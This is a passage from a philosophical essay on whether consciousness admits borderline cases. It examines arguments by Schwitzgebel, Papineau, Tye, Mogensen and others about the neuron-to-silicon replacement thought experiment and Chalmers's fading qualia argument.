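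The comparison with vehicles is more useful to someone who wants to resist Chalmers, because it shows that something can become a borderline case without fading first. A mechanic can take a bus apart piece by piece until it is unclear whether what remains is still a vehicle. If experience became borderline only by becoming less vivid, some systems before the borderline region would definitely have faint experiences and would make the same mistake as Joe.

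## Why do others hold that experience must have borderline cases?

A half-dismantled bus can be a borderline vehicle because there is no exact set of parts that a vehicle must have. Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness has borderline cases for much the same reason. To support this, he lists the possible answers to the question of which things are conscious and argues that only one is acceptable, rather than trying to prove his view by describing a borderline case.

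### Four possible answers

Either nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates the things that are conscious from the things that aren't, or there are borderline cases in between. These answers cover every possibility, so anyone who rejects the first three has to accept that there are borderline cases.

Some philosophers hold that nothing is conscious, because they think the word "conscious" carries false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial or that we can't be wrong about it. Schwitzgebel replies that they must still recognize some difference between a person with a headache and a person in dreamless sleep. Suppose we call someone "quasi-conscious" if they have whatever scientifically respectable property the first person has and the second lacks. Some things are quasi-conscious and others aren't, so we can still ask whether the line between them is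 sharp.

Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about panpsychism. If every electron is conscious, panpsychists must say whether every pair of electrons is a conscious system too, even a pair with one electron in your thumb and the other in a distant star. If they say yes, and say the same about every larger combination, they must accept that each particle in your body belongs to an enormous number of conscious systems. He estimates that writing this number down would take roughly 10⁷⁹ digits. Most panpsychists would prefer to say that only some combinations of particles, such as a living brain, form a conscious system. They then need a line between the combinations that do and those that don't, and that line must be either sharp or blurred.

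For this reason, panpsychism helps less with the replacement series than one might expect. If every particle is conscious, so are the particles in Robot's chips, but it doesn't follow that Robot as a whole sees a basketball game.

That leaves either a sharp line or borderline cases. Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line by posing his dilemma about sudden transitions and by pointing out how hard it is to find a creature with only a speck of experience. He also argues that nearly every scientific theory of consciousness bases it on something that comes in degrees.

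### How much is enough?

In global workspace theory, consciousness depends on how widely the brain broadcasts information. Information can reach more or fewer of the brain's systems, for a longer or shorter time. Daniel Dennett, who holds a similar view, compares consciousness to fame, and nobody thinks a person becomes famous at an exact number of admirers. The theory is even harder to apply to other animals. In jellyfish and snails, nerve signals coordinate movements of the whole body, but it is unclear whether this amounts to having a workspace.

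On higher-order theories, a creature must represent its own mental states to be conscious. Creatures can do this more or less well, and Schwitzgebel suggests that if consciousness requires a sophisticated form of it, social mammals and birds might be borderline cases. Other researchers base consciousness on certain kinds of learning, such as learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time, like a tone and a later puff of air. We can ask how long the gap must be and which senses the animal must be able to use. Bees learn flexibly, while sea hares (a kind of sea slug) apparently don't. If consciousness depends on flexible learning, land snails might be borderline cases.

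These theories don't imply that everything with a little of the relevant quantity is a little conscious. As *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* points out, we can say that height comes in degrees without saying that more people are tall than we thought.

A graded basis doesn't guarantee borderline cases. Weight comes in degrees, yet "heavier than exactly one kilogram" is a sharp description. If a workspace had to reach some exact size before there was any experience, consciousness would be sharp too. Schwitzgebel answers that none of these theories gives us any reason to expect an exact size. Epistemicists will say that there is an exact cutoff anyway, as they think there is for every vague word. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests that they ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the lowest energy state of a hydrogen atom". If it is more like "green", its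 border is no more special than the hidden border of any colour word.

The main exception is integrated information theory, whose axioms require every experience to be definite. Global workspace theory might also seem to be an exception, because in Dehaene's version information "ignites", which means it usually becomes available either to all the systems that use the workspace or to none of them. In a blog post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel accepts that this may make borderline cases unusual in humans, just as it is rarely unclear in basketball whether the ball has gone through the hoop.

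But he sees no reason a machine must work this way. A robot might send information about movement to one area and about speech to another, with few connections between the two. An item could then reach only some of the systems that might use it, which would be a kind of half-ignition. If very little information passed between the robot's parts, it might even be indeterminate whether it had a workspace.

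Schwitzgebel's conclusion assumes that consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes, and he does not claim to know that consciousness must be vague. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), he lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including determinacy, which means always being definitely present or definitely absent. He argues that we can't tell which of the ten are essential through introspection or conceptual analysis, and that science won't tell us soon.

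#### Where the replacement series differs

On these theories, there may be borderline cases among snails and foetuses, but Joe is not one. How widely a brain shares information, how well it represents its own states and how flexibly it learns all depend on its functional organization, which is the same throughout the replacement series. Every system in the series therefore has as much of each quantity as Dave has, so if one of these theories is true, all of them are conscious.

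For Joe to be a borderline case, consciousness must depend on something that the surgeon changes. Suppose experience is a kind of activity in living nerve tissue. The share of Dave's brain that is living tissue falls gradually from 100 per cent to zero, and we have no biological reason to think that its activity stops being brain activity at any exact percentage. Schwitzgebel's argument then applies fully. So people who think that experience needs living neurons have the most reason both to treat Joe as a borderline case and to deny that Robot is conscious.

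### When a word has two candidate meanings

The philosopher David Papineau thinks consciousness can be indeterminate without lying between two extremes. He illustrates this with an example from Block, which Schwitzgebel quotes. The Inuit had a word for whale oil, and then a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked just like it. The old word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance of a certain biological or chemical type. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, so there may be no answer as to whether the word applied. The product isn't halfway between whale oil and something else, and testing it further wouldn't help, because we already know exactly what it is.

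Papineau thinks "conscious" has the same problem. In ordinary people, a certain functional state always occurs together with a certain neural activity. We learned to use the word for cases where both were present, and Papineau thinks our use of it doesn't settle which of the two it names. Robot has the functional state but not the neural activity, so it is like the petroleum. The following table shows what each meaning would imply, assuming it is vague how many living neurons the neural activity needs.

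| What "conscious" names | Dave | Joe | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The functional state | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| The neural activity | Conscious | Indeterminate | Not conscious |
| Not settled between the two | Conscious | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

In the second row, Joe is a borderline case because he has about half of his neurons. In the third, Robot is also a borderline case, although it has no neurons. Joe's status is now unsettled because it is unclear both which property the word names and whether he has one of the properties it might name.

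The third row has another odd result. If "conscious" names the functional state, there is no cut-off in the series, because Robot is as conscious as Dave. If it names the neural activity, a supervaluationist will say that there is a cut-off, but not that it falls at any particular point. So if the word's meaning doesn't settle which of the two it names, it is neither true nor false that experience ends somewhere between Dave and Robot.

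Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is indeterminate in this way. He thinks it refers to the obvious property that clear examples of experience share, and that there is little doubt about which property that is. We may not know whether the property is functional or neural, but he would count that as ignorance on our part, not indeterminacy in the word. Even if Papineau is right, he adds, Schwitzgebel's argument would still work, because each of the candidate properties probably has borderline cases. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) also concludes that Papineau's argument fails.

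Schwitzgebel's objection is a good one if experience has a single nature for the word "experience" to refer to. But all of his examples come from people who have both the functional state and the neural activity, so the examples can't show which of the two the word refers to. A physicalist who thinks experience is nothing more than such properties needs some other reason to think that the word refers to one and not the other.

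Papineau's view is harder to accept from the patient's perspective. He writes that it isn't vague how things are for the silicon double. Schwitzgebel finds the wording unclear, but one natural reading is that all the facts about the double are settled and only whether the word applies is unsettled. Suppose the surgeon tells Dave that his brain will keep its functional organization and lose its neural activity. Dave asks whether he will still feel his headache. If Papineau is right, she has already told him everything there is to know. Dave will almost certainly think she has left out the one fact he cares about. A consistent physicalist may have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that Dave is mistaken.

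### If experience is sharp, which theories are false?

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases because it depends on graded physical processes. He acknowledges that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases could instead conclude that consciousness doesn't depend on such processes in the usual way.

In 2006, Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of three theories are false. Two of them are the identity theory, on which experiences are brain processes, and functionalism, on which they are functional states. Both conflict with a sharp concept of experience. If an experience is a complex process or state, and it can be indeterminate whether that process or state is occurring, then it can be indeterminate whether the experience is occurring.

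The third theory is a form of dualism, for which the problem is less obvious because the brain process could be vague while the accompanying experience was sharp. But the dualist then has to say what the law connecting them implies when it is indeterminate whether the process is occurring. Antony's argument applies to any dualist who correlates experience with a complex physical or functional property.

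### Can a fundamental law have a vague condition?

A dualist who wants borderline cases might try to build vagueness into the law that links brains to experience. Suppose it is a law that any brain with enough information sharing has experience. "Enough" is vague, so some brains would seem to be borderline cases with borderline experience.

Such a law is hard to make sense of if vagueness comes from language. Imagine a law that large objects repel each other. If we put two middle-sized boulders side by side in empty space, they will either start to move apart or they won't, however we define "large". Either the real law contains an exact size that we haven't stated, or the force increases smoothly with size. A dualist thinks of experience as a further feature of the world, like the movement of the boulders. So her law must either contain an exact amount of information sharing or make experience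 increase smoothly from nothing, unless she says that the world itself can leave it indeterminate whether an experience occurs. That is a much stranger claim than that a word has no exact meaning.

Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, gives a formal argument for a similar conclusion. He assumes a version of supervaluationism on which it is never vague whether a thing has a particular property. It can only be vague which properties a word covers. To see the difference, suppose that consciousness is brain activity at about 40 cycles per second, and that someone's neurons are firing in a rhythm of 39.87. It is definite that they have this rhythm. What may be vague is whether having it counts as having an experience. A physicalist can happily say this about borderline cases, but Perkins argues that many dualists cannot. The dualists he has in mind believe the following:

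1. Every experiential property is fundamental.
2. Every fundamental property is either physical or experiential.
3. Every physical property is definitely not experiential, and every experiential property is definitely not physical.

Perkins adds a fourth premise, that every property is either definitely fundamental or definitely not. Suppose it is vague whether some property P is experiential. If P is definitely not fundamental, then by premise 1 it is definitely not experiential. If P is definitely fundamental, then by premise 2 it is physical or experiential. If it is physical, then by premise 3 it is definitely not experiential. If it is experiential, then by premise 3 it is definitely not physical, so by premise 2 it must be definitely experiential. In every case P is either definitely experiential or definitely not, so it is not a borderline case after all.

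The fourth premise is the easiest to question. Perkins supports it by saying he can't imagine a series of properties that leads by tiny steps from a fundamental one to a non-fundamental one. He considers a possible exception. "Before" and "after" can each be defined in terms of the other, so perhaps one is fundamental but it is indeterminate which. Even if this is right, the exception requires a pair of properties that mirror each other, and he sees no reason to think P has such a partner.

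If the argument works, these dualists must accept that a foetus becomes conscious at an exact moment. Perkins divides its development into picoseconds. By his figures, even the fastest nerve signals travel only about the width of an atom in one picosecond. Yet the foetus would have no experience at one picosecond and some at the next. He finds this deeply counterintuitive, though he admits that people who already reject borderline consciousness may accept it.

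He also describes two weaker kinds of dualism that avoid the problem. One allows that some physical properties are borderline cases of experience, so dualism isn't definitely true of them. The other adds a third class of fundamental properties, which Perkins calls exotic. These aren't physical, and it is vague whether some of them are experiential. On this view, Dave's experience might be replaced by exotic properties somewhere around Joe. This is consistent, but nobody has detected an exotic property, and it is hard to think of a reason to believe in them apart from wanting to avoid an exact border.

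### From exact laws to conscious salt

Goff argues that dualists' concept of consciousness commits them to treating it as sharp. If vagueness belongs only to language, a vague word has several exact candidate meanings. We can find the candidates for "tall" just by thinking, such as "at least 6 feet" and "at least 6 feet 1 inch". Dualists typically argue that experience is nonphysical because zombies are conceivable. This works only if the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is, since otherwise consciousness could be physical without our being able to tell from the concept. But then, if "conscious" were vague, we should be able to find its candidate meanings by thinking too. The only candidates anyone can find are functional or behavioural, which dualists already reject.

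The concept may not reveal so much. According to Simon in *What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?*, the relevant premise is that our most general concept of consciousness acquaints us with the property itself. You could accept this about the concept you form of a pain while attending to it, but still doubt it about a general concept that has to cover every possible creature.

Goff retells the biblical story of Lot's wife, imagining that God turns her into a pillar of salt by slightly adjusting one particle at a time. If Lot's wife is conscious, the pillar isn't, and there are no borderline cases, then a slight adjustment to a single particle must have ended her consciousness. That would require the kind of exact law that Goff finds implausible. The dualist can avoid such a law by giving up the assumption that the pillar isn't conscious.

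Many people will find a conscious pillar of salt at least as hard to believe as an exact law. Panpsychism also removes only the border between some experience and none. Lot's wife never turns into something with no experience, but the salt presumably doesn't have her memories. Her rich human experience must have ended at some stage, and we can still ask whether it ended gradually or suddenly, as we can with Dave's.

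### Tye's sharp ingredient

Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, explains how his change of mind about vagueness led him away from orthodox physicalism. He restates a paradox from his 2021 book, which we can set out as follows:

1. Consciousness is sharp.
2. Every plausible physical candidate for being consciousness is vague.
3. So consciousness is nonphysical.
4. If it is nonphysical, then at some stage in evolution something new and sharp suddenly appeared, without explanation, when certain vague physical conditions arose.
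5. That is very hard to believe.

A physicalist might object to step 2 that consciousness could be a sharp physical property, such as brain activity at exactly 40 cycles per second. Tye replies that exactly 40.0001, or any of endlessly many other values, would be just as good a candidate. These candidates differ from one another, so they can't all be consciousness, and since none has a better claim than the rest, Tye concludes that none of them is. This is persuasive if we already know everything that could favour one candidate. But one could have a better claim that we can't yet recognise, and a future theory might single out a value that looks unremarkable now.

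Tye denies that consciousness appeared during evolution. He thinks that the basic particles of matter already have a sharp ingredient of it, which he calls consciousness*. This ingredient has no varieties, so a quark doesn't see red or feel pain. To be an experience, a state must have the ingredient and also represent something. An experience of red is a conscious* state that represents red. Tye compares this with belief. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain have the same content, so something else must make one a belief and the other a desire. In the same way, consciousness* makes a state that represents something an experience. What an experience represents can be vague, but consciousness* itself is always either present or absent.

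Tye doesn't think that rocks are conscious, so he uses global workspace theory to explain how consciousness* gets from particles to some large things and not others. If a brain state has the right role in the workspace, consciousness* transfers to it from its parts, just as a group of graceful dancers can be graceful as a whole if they are arranged in the right way.

The difficulty is that it can be vague whether a state has the right role. Tye says the transfer happens only if the condition is "definitely met". He imagines a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, and there are no borderline cases of being in the club.

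The nightclub analogy doesn't solve the problem, because "definitely good-looking" has no exact border either. A doorman decides about each person, and his decisions create a line that the rule doesn't contain. If something similar happens in nature, a tiny change in how widely a brain shares a piece of information can determine whether there is any experience of it. Reviewing Tye's 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau makes the same complaint. He says it would be arbitrary for one borderline arrangement of particles to receive consciousness* and another not to, and he can't see why this should count against physicalists but not against Tye.

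Borderline cases might be rare if the brain had an on/off switch for consciousness, and Tye thinks it may have one. He cites a patient with epilepsy who became unresponsive, with her eyes open, whenever doctors stimulated her claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, and regained consciousness each time they stopped. But a man with no working claustrum is conscious, so Tye suggests that brains can also start consciousness by another route. Even if the switch is real, it doesn't show that consciousness is sharp. A quarter-turn of a tap can take the water from nothing to a gush, but there are still borderline cases of gushing.

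#### Another replacement series

Tye's theory seems to imply that Robot is conscious. The particles in a chip have consciousness* just as the particles in a neuron do, and every system in the series has the same kind of workspace as Dave. The transfer should therefore happen in all of them.

But a different series brings the original problem back. P.D. Magnus described it in a comment on *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel's blog post about Tye's book. Magnus imagines that a spacecraft returns with particles that lack consciousness*, and that some of their electrons change places with electrons in his body. Swapping one or two would surely make no difference. But what about a thousand, or 10²³, or all of them? The new electrons behave exactly like the old ones, so his workspace is unaffected. If consciousness* is sharp in whole people as well as in particles, it must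 disappear from him at some particular exchange.

Schwitzgebel suggests on Tye's behalf that a single conscious* particle might be enough to make the whole person conscious, or that the two kinds of particle might repel each other. He calls these replies inelegant, and they do look invented to save the theory. Tye has a better answer if the laws of nature guarantee that every particle has consciousness*, since the exchange could then never happen. But he can't say that particles without consciousness* are inconceivable, because he uses them to explain how zombies would differ from us.

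#### Giving up sharpness

*Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* also questions whether there is a paradox. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument for vagueness is about as strong as ordinary materialism, whereas Tye describes our inability to conceive of borderline cases as only "prima facie evidence" that consciousness is sharp. A materialist should therefore look for another explanation of why we can't conceive of them. Schwitzgebel also points out that Tye's book ends up allowing borderline cases, because the representational content of consciousness is vague, but doesn't make them easier to conceive of. Tye replies in a comment on the post that these cases are borderline only in what a person experiences. If so, it is still definite that the person experiences something, and the workspace condition still threatens to produce cases in which it is indeterminate whether there is any experience.

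Papineau recommends giving up the first step of the paradox. He thinks we could say that consciousness is a certain kind of representation that guides thought and action, admit that this is vague, and stop looking for a hidden ingredient in quarks. Our conviction that consciousness is sharp, he thinks, may be left over from dualism. Like Antony, he compares consciousness to life. People who believed in a vital force thought that a thing either had it or didn't, and now that we don't believe in it, we accept viruses as borderline cases.

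Tye rejects this comparison. He says we can easily believe that there never was a vital force, but it seems absurd to suppose that there was never any experience. Papineau replies in his review that nobody is asking us to believe this. People were wrong about what life involved, but there were living things all along, and we might likewise be wrong to think that experience involves something nonphysical. This reply is fair, and a physicalist has good reason to accept it. It won't persuade dualists, who believe in something nonphysical because of arguments about zombies, not because they assume that consciousness is sharp.

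## Does the argument for silicon consciousness survive if the middle cases are indeterminate?

If experience is a physical process with vague borders, someone who denies that Robot is conscious can describe the replacement series without giving anyone a faded experience. Mogensen gives two such descriptions. In one, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience. In the other, vivid experience ends at an exact point that nobody can find, and he argues that this isn't mysterious. In both, he accepts Chalmers's claim that conscious people are generally right about their own experience, so neither description requires a rational person who mistakes pale pink for bright red.

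### Neither faded nor definitely gone

Let E be Dave's whole experience of the basketball game. According to Mogensen, the series has three stages:

1. Near Dave's end, it is determinate that a system has E.
2. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether a system has E, and determinate that it has no other experience.
3. Near Robot's end, it is determinate that a system has no experience at all.

Mogensen's argument depends on the claim that systems in the middle have no experience other than E. Without that claim, a borderline case of E might still definitely have some fainter experience, just as a shade on the border of scarlet may definitely be red, and Joe would be as mistaken as before. Because Mogensen rules out every other experience, it is indeterminate whether Joe experiences anything.

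Supervaluationists consider different ways of making vague words precise, and nobody is mistaken on any of them. On some, Joe has all of E, and his remarks about the vivid uniforms are correct. On the others, he has no experience to misdescribe. None of them makes him a conscious person who sees pale pink. If truth comes in degrees, each replacement makes it slightly less true that the system has E, a fully vivid experience, but never makes it true that the system has a dim one.

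There is also no particular step at which experience suddenly disappears, because "this system has E and the next one does not" isn't true of any pair of neighbours. This answers Chalmers's complaints about sudden disappearance fairly well. It isn't true of any neuron, or any handful of molecules, that replacing it wipes out a field of experience. Nobody has to defend a threshold of 50 per cent over one of 25 per cent, because no percentage is the right one. If the indeterminacy comes from a vague description such as "brain activity", the laws of nature contain no break either.

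### A bronze statue that turns to gold

The series would go this way if a certain kind of biological theory were true. Suppose that E is identical to a pattern of neural activity, N, that spans the brain. Mogensen takes from Dehaene the idea that conscious activity links distant groups of neurons into one coherent representation, although Dehaene thinks a machine could be conscious. An experience with a different character would be a different pattern. But each chip does exactly what its neuron would have done, so the surgeon never changes the pattern. If any system in the series has a brain-wide pattern of neural activity, that pattern is N.

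Replacing neurons changes how much of the pattern is neural. "Neural" is vague, since there is presumably no exact share of the active matter that has to be living tissue for the pattern to count as neural. "Biological" is vague in the same way, so people who think consciousness requires some other kind of living matter can give the same account.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which tiny pieces are replaced with gold, keeping the shape exactly the same, until no bronze is left. At some stage, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue, and therefore indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue of Aristotle. But it is determinate all along that there is no bronze statue of anyone else, because the replacements don't change the likeness. Similarly, the surgeon changes what Joe's brain is made of, which doesn't turn his experiences of red into experiences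 of pink.

The statue comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks consciousness must either fade or disappear suddenly. It is weaker evidence that experience would behave the same way. A patient halfway through the replacements would think there was more to discover than how much of his brain was silicon, and a physicalist who uses the comparison has to say he is wrong.

Many dualists can't use the vagueness of "brain activity" to argue that the middle cases are indeterminate. They think experience is something further that brain activity produces, so the vagueness need not carry over to experience.

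### A borderline subject who insists that he is conscious

Joe will say that he is conscious as firmly as Dave does. Mogensen sees no problem in this, because Robot says the same, and anyone who supposes that Robot is unconscious already accepts that a system can be wrong about whether it is conscious. Chalmers's objection to fading depends on a generalization about conscious beings, and Joe is not determinately one of them. The generalization also comes from observation, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of borderline consciousness, so we have no evidence about how well such a subject would judge his own condition.

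This seems right about Joe's claim to see bright red. His claim to be *definitely* conscious is slightly more awkward. If we make "conscious" precise in a way that includes Joe, he has a vivid experience, though he is wrong to think he definitely has it. But this mistake is about how close he is to a border, and the border depends on how many of his neurons are alive. Dave can't tell by introspection what his brain is made of, so it would be no surprise if Joe couldn't either.

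Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers can't rely on the judgments of systems in the middle, even if their experience fades in the ordinary way. The argument is for people who haven't decided whether Robot is conscious. Robot reports vivid colours, and if these people already trusted such reports, they wouldn't need the argument. They should also distrust a system that differs from Robot by one neuron. They trust Dave, at the other end, but they have as much reason to extend their distrust of Robot to the systems in between as to extend their trust of Dave.

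Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's errors would be unsurprising. Suppose, as an oversimplification, that one part of the brain checks for experiences by sending signals to the other parts. To check for an experience of red, it sends a signal to the occipital lobe, which processes vision. If the surgeon has replaced that lobe with silicon, the signal that comes back will be the same whether or not there is any such experience.

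Chalmers could reply that he isn't relying on Joe's reports. Anyone who says that Joe's experience has faded already accepts that Joe is conscious, and conscious beings are usually right about their own experience. But all our evidence for that generalization comes from people whose brains are made entirely of living cells. Someone who suspects that the material matters has some reason to doubt that the generalization applies to Joe. So even readers who reject Mogensen's description of the middle cases may find the objection to fading weaker than Chalmers thinks.

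### Is there a last definite case?

If there is an exact last system that determinately has E, replacing one more neuron takes the patient from determinately having E to being a borderline case, which looks like another sharp step.

Such a step would be much smaller than sudden disappearance. Suppose there are a billion acceptable ways of making "brain activity" precise, each drawing the line at a different neuron. The last definite case has E on all of them, and the next case has E on all but the strictest. If experience disappeared suddenly in Chalmers's sense, a system with E on every way of drawing the line would come just before a system with E on none.

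Supervaluationists can avoid even this step by saying that it is also vague where the borderline cases begin, so no particular step takes anyone from determinate to indeterminate experience. But they still have to accept that there is a last determinate case somewhere, just as they accept that E ends somewhere. If they say that "determinately determinate" is vague too, they must also accept that there is a last determinately determinate case somewhere.

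This problem is probably tolerable if you found sudden disappearance hard to believe because you were worried about arbitrary points or broken laws. But if you can't believe that replacing one more neuron could ever take someone from a vivid experience to none, you will want an explanation of how it could. Mogensen offers his second description partly for readers who feel this way.

### Handwriting that fades

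Epistemicists need such an explanation even more, because they believe that vague words have exact but hidden boundaries. If replacing one particular neuron stops a pattern from being brain activity, and E is a pattern of brain activity, then replacing that neuron ends a vivid experience.

Mogensen's explanation uses an analogy with handwriting that gets fainter and fainter. The sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as anyone can read it. The pencil marks are the vehicle, and their meaning is the content. An experience has content too. Dave's experience represents a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, although the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. Mogensen suggests that the surgeon degrades only the vehicle, so Joe sees bright yellow for as long as he sees anything.

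Mogensen explains why Joe would notice nothing by assuming that we know our experiences mainly through their content. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we end up attending to the blue of the sky. Some philosophers conclude that we can never attend directly to any feature of an experience other than its content. Mogensen assumes only that doing so is rare or difficult. Joe is right about what he sees, since his experience has the same content as Dave's. If the worn-out vehicle made some further difference to his experience, he would probably miss it, but that would not be baffling.

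Pain is a harder case than colour, because people easily notice that a headache is getting worse, and philosophers disagree about whether its intensity is part of what it represents. But this would be a problem for Mogensen only if the worn-out vehicle made Joe's headache milder, and he doesn't have to say that it would.

The more serious difficulty is that the handwriting fades, whereas Joe's brain does not. The last sentence on the page is hard to read because it contains so little graphite, but Joe's chips carry every signal at full strength. A closer comparison would be a sentence in bronze letters that someone gradually recasts in gold. The finished sentence would still describe Teru's socks as yellow. Mogensen allows that something like this may happen in the replacement series, with an unconscious vehicle of similar content coming into being as the conscious one ceases to exist. If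 so, the content stops being conscious at the cut-off but does not itself end, and the handwriting example has no equivalent of that change.

His statue is the better comparison here. If there is an exact point at which the statue stops being bronze, the last bronze statue in the series is just as good a likeness of Aristotle as the first. So a tiny change of material can end something complete, if being made of that material is part of what it is. This doesn't explain why experience should need a particular material, but people who hold a biological theory already believe it does.

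Someone who is sure that experience has no borderline cases can still use this reply. If "brain activity" has an exact but hidden border, "conscious" could be a sharp word that applies to exactly the same systems. Mogensen points out that epistemicists may therefore not need to assume that consciousness is vague.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

The pencil fades evenly, but it matters which marks disappear first. If you rub out only the word "yellow", the remaining sentence still means that Teru is wearing brightly coloured socks. Mogensen considers a similar possibility for the replacement series, in which the surgeon has replaced all the neurons that encode visual information and no others. The patient at this stage is called Joe.

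Joe would presumably hear the crowd, smell the junk food and feel his headache, but see nothing. The neurons that encode those other experiences are all alive, so it is hard to see why the experiences would be borderline. Yet Joe would go on admiring the red and yellow uniforms. He would definitely be conscious but wrong about whether he could see at all, so Chalmers's objection to fading would apply in full. Similarly, if the statue's admirers work upwards from the feet and stop at the neck, they leave a definitely bronze head on a definitely gold body.

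Mogensen's answer is that Joe would not lose only his sight. He argues for this in three steps:

1. Any part of a person's experience is conscious only because there is a total experience to which it belongs. This is phenomenal holism.
2. A total experience is a brain-wide pattern of neural activity that combines information from many groups of neurons, and the parts of the experience are parts of that pattern.
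3. So activity in one part of the network is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern of neural activity. This is neural holism.

The neurons that encode the noise of the crowd are therefore not enough for an experience of noise. They have to belong to a larger pattern, which in Joe includes his silicon visual system. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has all of Dave's experience, including the colours. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether Joe has any of the experience.

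Mogensen argues that this does not imply that people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex lose all their experience. In these patients, the remaining neurons form a coherent pattern that lacks visual information, whereas in Joe they form a pattern that includes visual information, part of which is in silicon. The table compares the two cases with the view that each sense can be conscious independently.

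| | Person blinded by brain damage | Joe, with silicon in place of his visual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Visual information in the network | Missing | Present, carried by chips |
| If each sense is conscious independently | Hears but does not see | Hears but does not see |
| If neural holism is true | Hears but does not see | Has all of E, or none of it, or it is indeterminate which |

Neural holism has surprising consequences. If Joe's network still counts as brain activity, he really sees the uniforms, although all the neurons that used to encode them are gone. Even someone who believes consciousness is biological would then have to accept that silicon can carry the visual part of an experience, as long as enough of the rest of the network is alive. If the network doesn't count as brain activity, Joe feels no headache, although every neuron that encodes it is alive and working normally.

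A stranger consequence is that switching off part of the system could make Joe conscious. Suppose the surgeon continues until the only living part left is a network that could support hearing by itself, and the whole system definitely no longer counts as a brain. Joe now has no experience. Then she switches off all the chips, and the living network keeps working on its own. Joe is now like a person with severe brain damage who can still hear, and Mogensen's treatment of blindness suggests that he would be conscious, so he would start to hear the crowd. This isn't contradictory, and integrated information theory has similar results for connected hemispheres. But some people will find it as hard to believe as Joe being blind without knowing it.

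### Are the parts of an experience conscious on their own?

Our confidence in neural holism should depend largely on the case for phenomenal holism. In a 2024 version of his paper, Mogensen called his reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his response. In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, Bayne (2010) defends holism against atomism, the view that a person's experience is built from states that are each independently conscious.

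Atomists disagree about how small these states are. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels think that each stage of visual processing has its own "micro-consciousness", for colour, motion or shape. Victor Lamme's less extreme theory is that visual experience arises when signals pass back and forth between lower and higher regions of the visual cortex. Bayne points out that this theory does not require the different senses to join in a single process.

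Bayne's main argument is that atomists have to explain why our experiences all belong to one overall experience. If some mechanism joined independent pieces, we would expect it to fail sometimes and leave a person with loose fragments of experience, but Bayne knows of no disorder like this. Even if a split-brain patient's two hemispheres each had a separate stream of consciousness, he says, this would be more like splitting a coconut with an axe than separating an orange into its segments. He adds that people usually lose and regain consciousness as a whole, not one sense at a time.

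The senses also influence one another before anything reaches experience. If someone plays you the syllable "ba" while you watch lips form "ga", you will probably hear "da". A single flash can look like two if two beeps accompany it. Bayne thinks such effects count against the idea that each sense generates its own experience in isolation, but he accepts that they don't refute every form of atomism.

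Atomists can reply that brain damage sometimes removes one kind of experience and spares the rest. For example, activity in a visual area called MT is closely connected with experiencing motion. Bayne answers that this shows only that MT affects which experience a person has. Nobody would expect an isolated slice of MT to see anything, however strongly it was electrically stimulated.

But Joe's remaining neurons, unlike neurons in a bottle, are connected to a great deal of other living tissue, including whatever keeps a person awake. Bayne's arguments support the claim that a part of an experience depends on some larger whole. They don't show that the whole must include the silicon visual system, or that replacing one part with silicon could make it indeterminate whether the other parts are conscious. To get that result, Mogensen has to combine holism with the view that the whole experience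 is a pattern of specifically neural activity in the entire network.

Bayne gives holists a way to resist the most obvious objection, which is that hearing must be a separate experience inside Dave's larger one because a blind person can hear a basketball game without seeing it. Bayne compares this to a football match with five minutes of stoppage time. If the referee had blown the whistle a minute earlier, there would have been a complete match with four minutes of stoppage time, but it doesn't follow that the longer match contains a shorter one. Likewise, Joe's living neurons could support an experience by themselves, but this doesn't show that they do so while they are part of a larger network.

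#### What if holism is false?

Mogensen argues that rejecting holism may not help Chalmers. Some of the best reasons for rejecting it come from local theories such as Lamme's, on which activity at the back of the brain can be conscious without being available for report. If such a theory is true, healthy people can have experiences they cannot judge accurately. Chalmers would then lose the generalization he uses against fading.

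This is a good argument against a perfect match between experience and judgment, but the mismatch is of a different kind from Joe's. On a local theory, people may have experiences they fail to report, whereas Joe reports visual experiences he doesn't have. Someone could accept that we often overlook part of what we experience and still find it incredible that a healthy, rational person could be completely blind and not know it.

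Chalmers could also look for a reason to reject holism that doesn't depend on a local theory. Mogensen mentions one from the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, whose *Experiences and their Parts* (2014) also argues that people can reject holism without thinking of experience as an assembly of building blocks. Mogensen thinks his own version of holism escapes Lee's objections because it is weaker than most. For instance, he allows that the same pain can continue while the rest of a person's experience changes, just as the same sound wave can pass from air into water.

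According to Mogensen, Chalmers himself accepts holism, with some caveats, and so can't use the visual-neurons case against a biological theory. The evidence that Chalmers accepts holism is less clear than Mogensen suggests. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) suggest that total experiences may be basic and their parts derivative, which would explain why experience is unified. They find this somewhat plausible, but they call it "highly speculative" and say that much remains to be worked out. Chalmers could give it up without much embarrassment. He could also keep it and deny, as he presumably would, that total experiences are identical to patterns of neural activity.

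### Does it beg the question to insist that experience is sharp?

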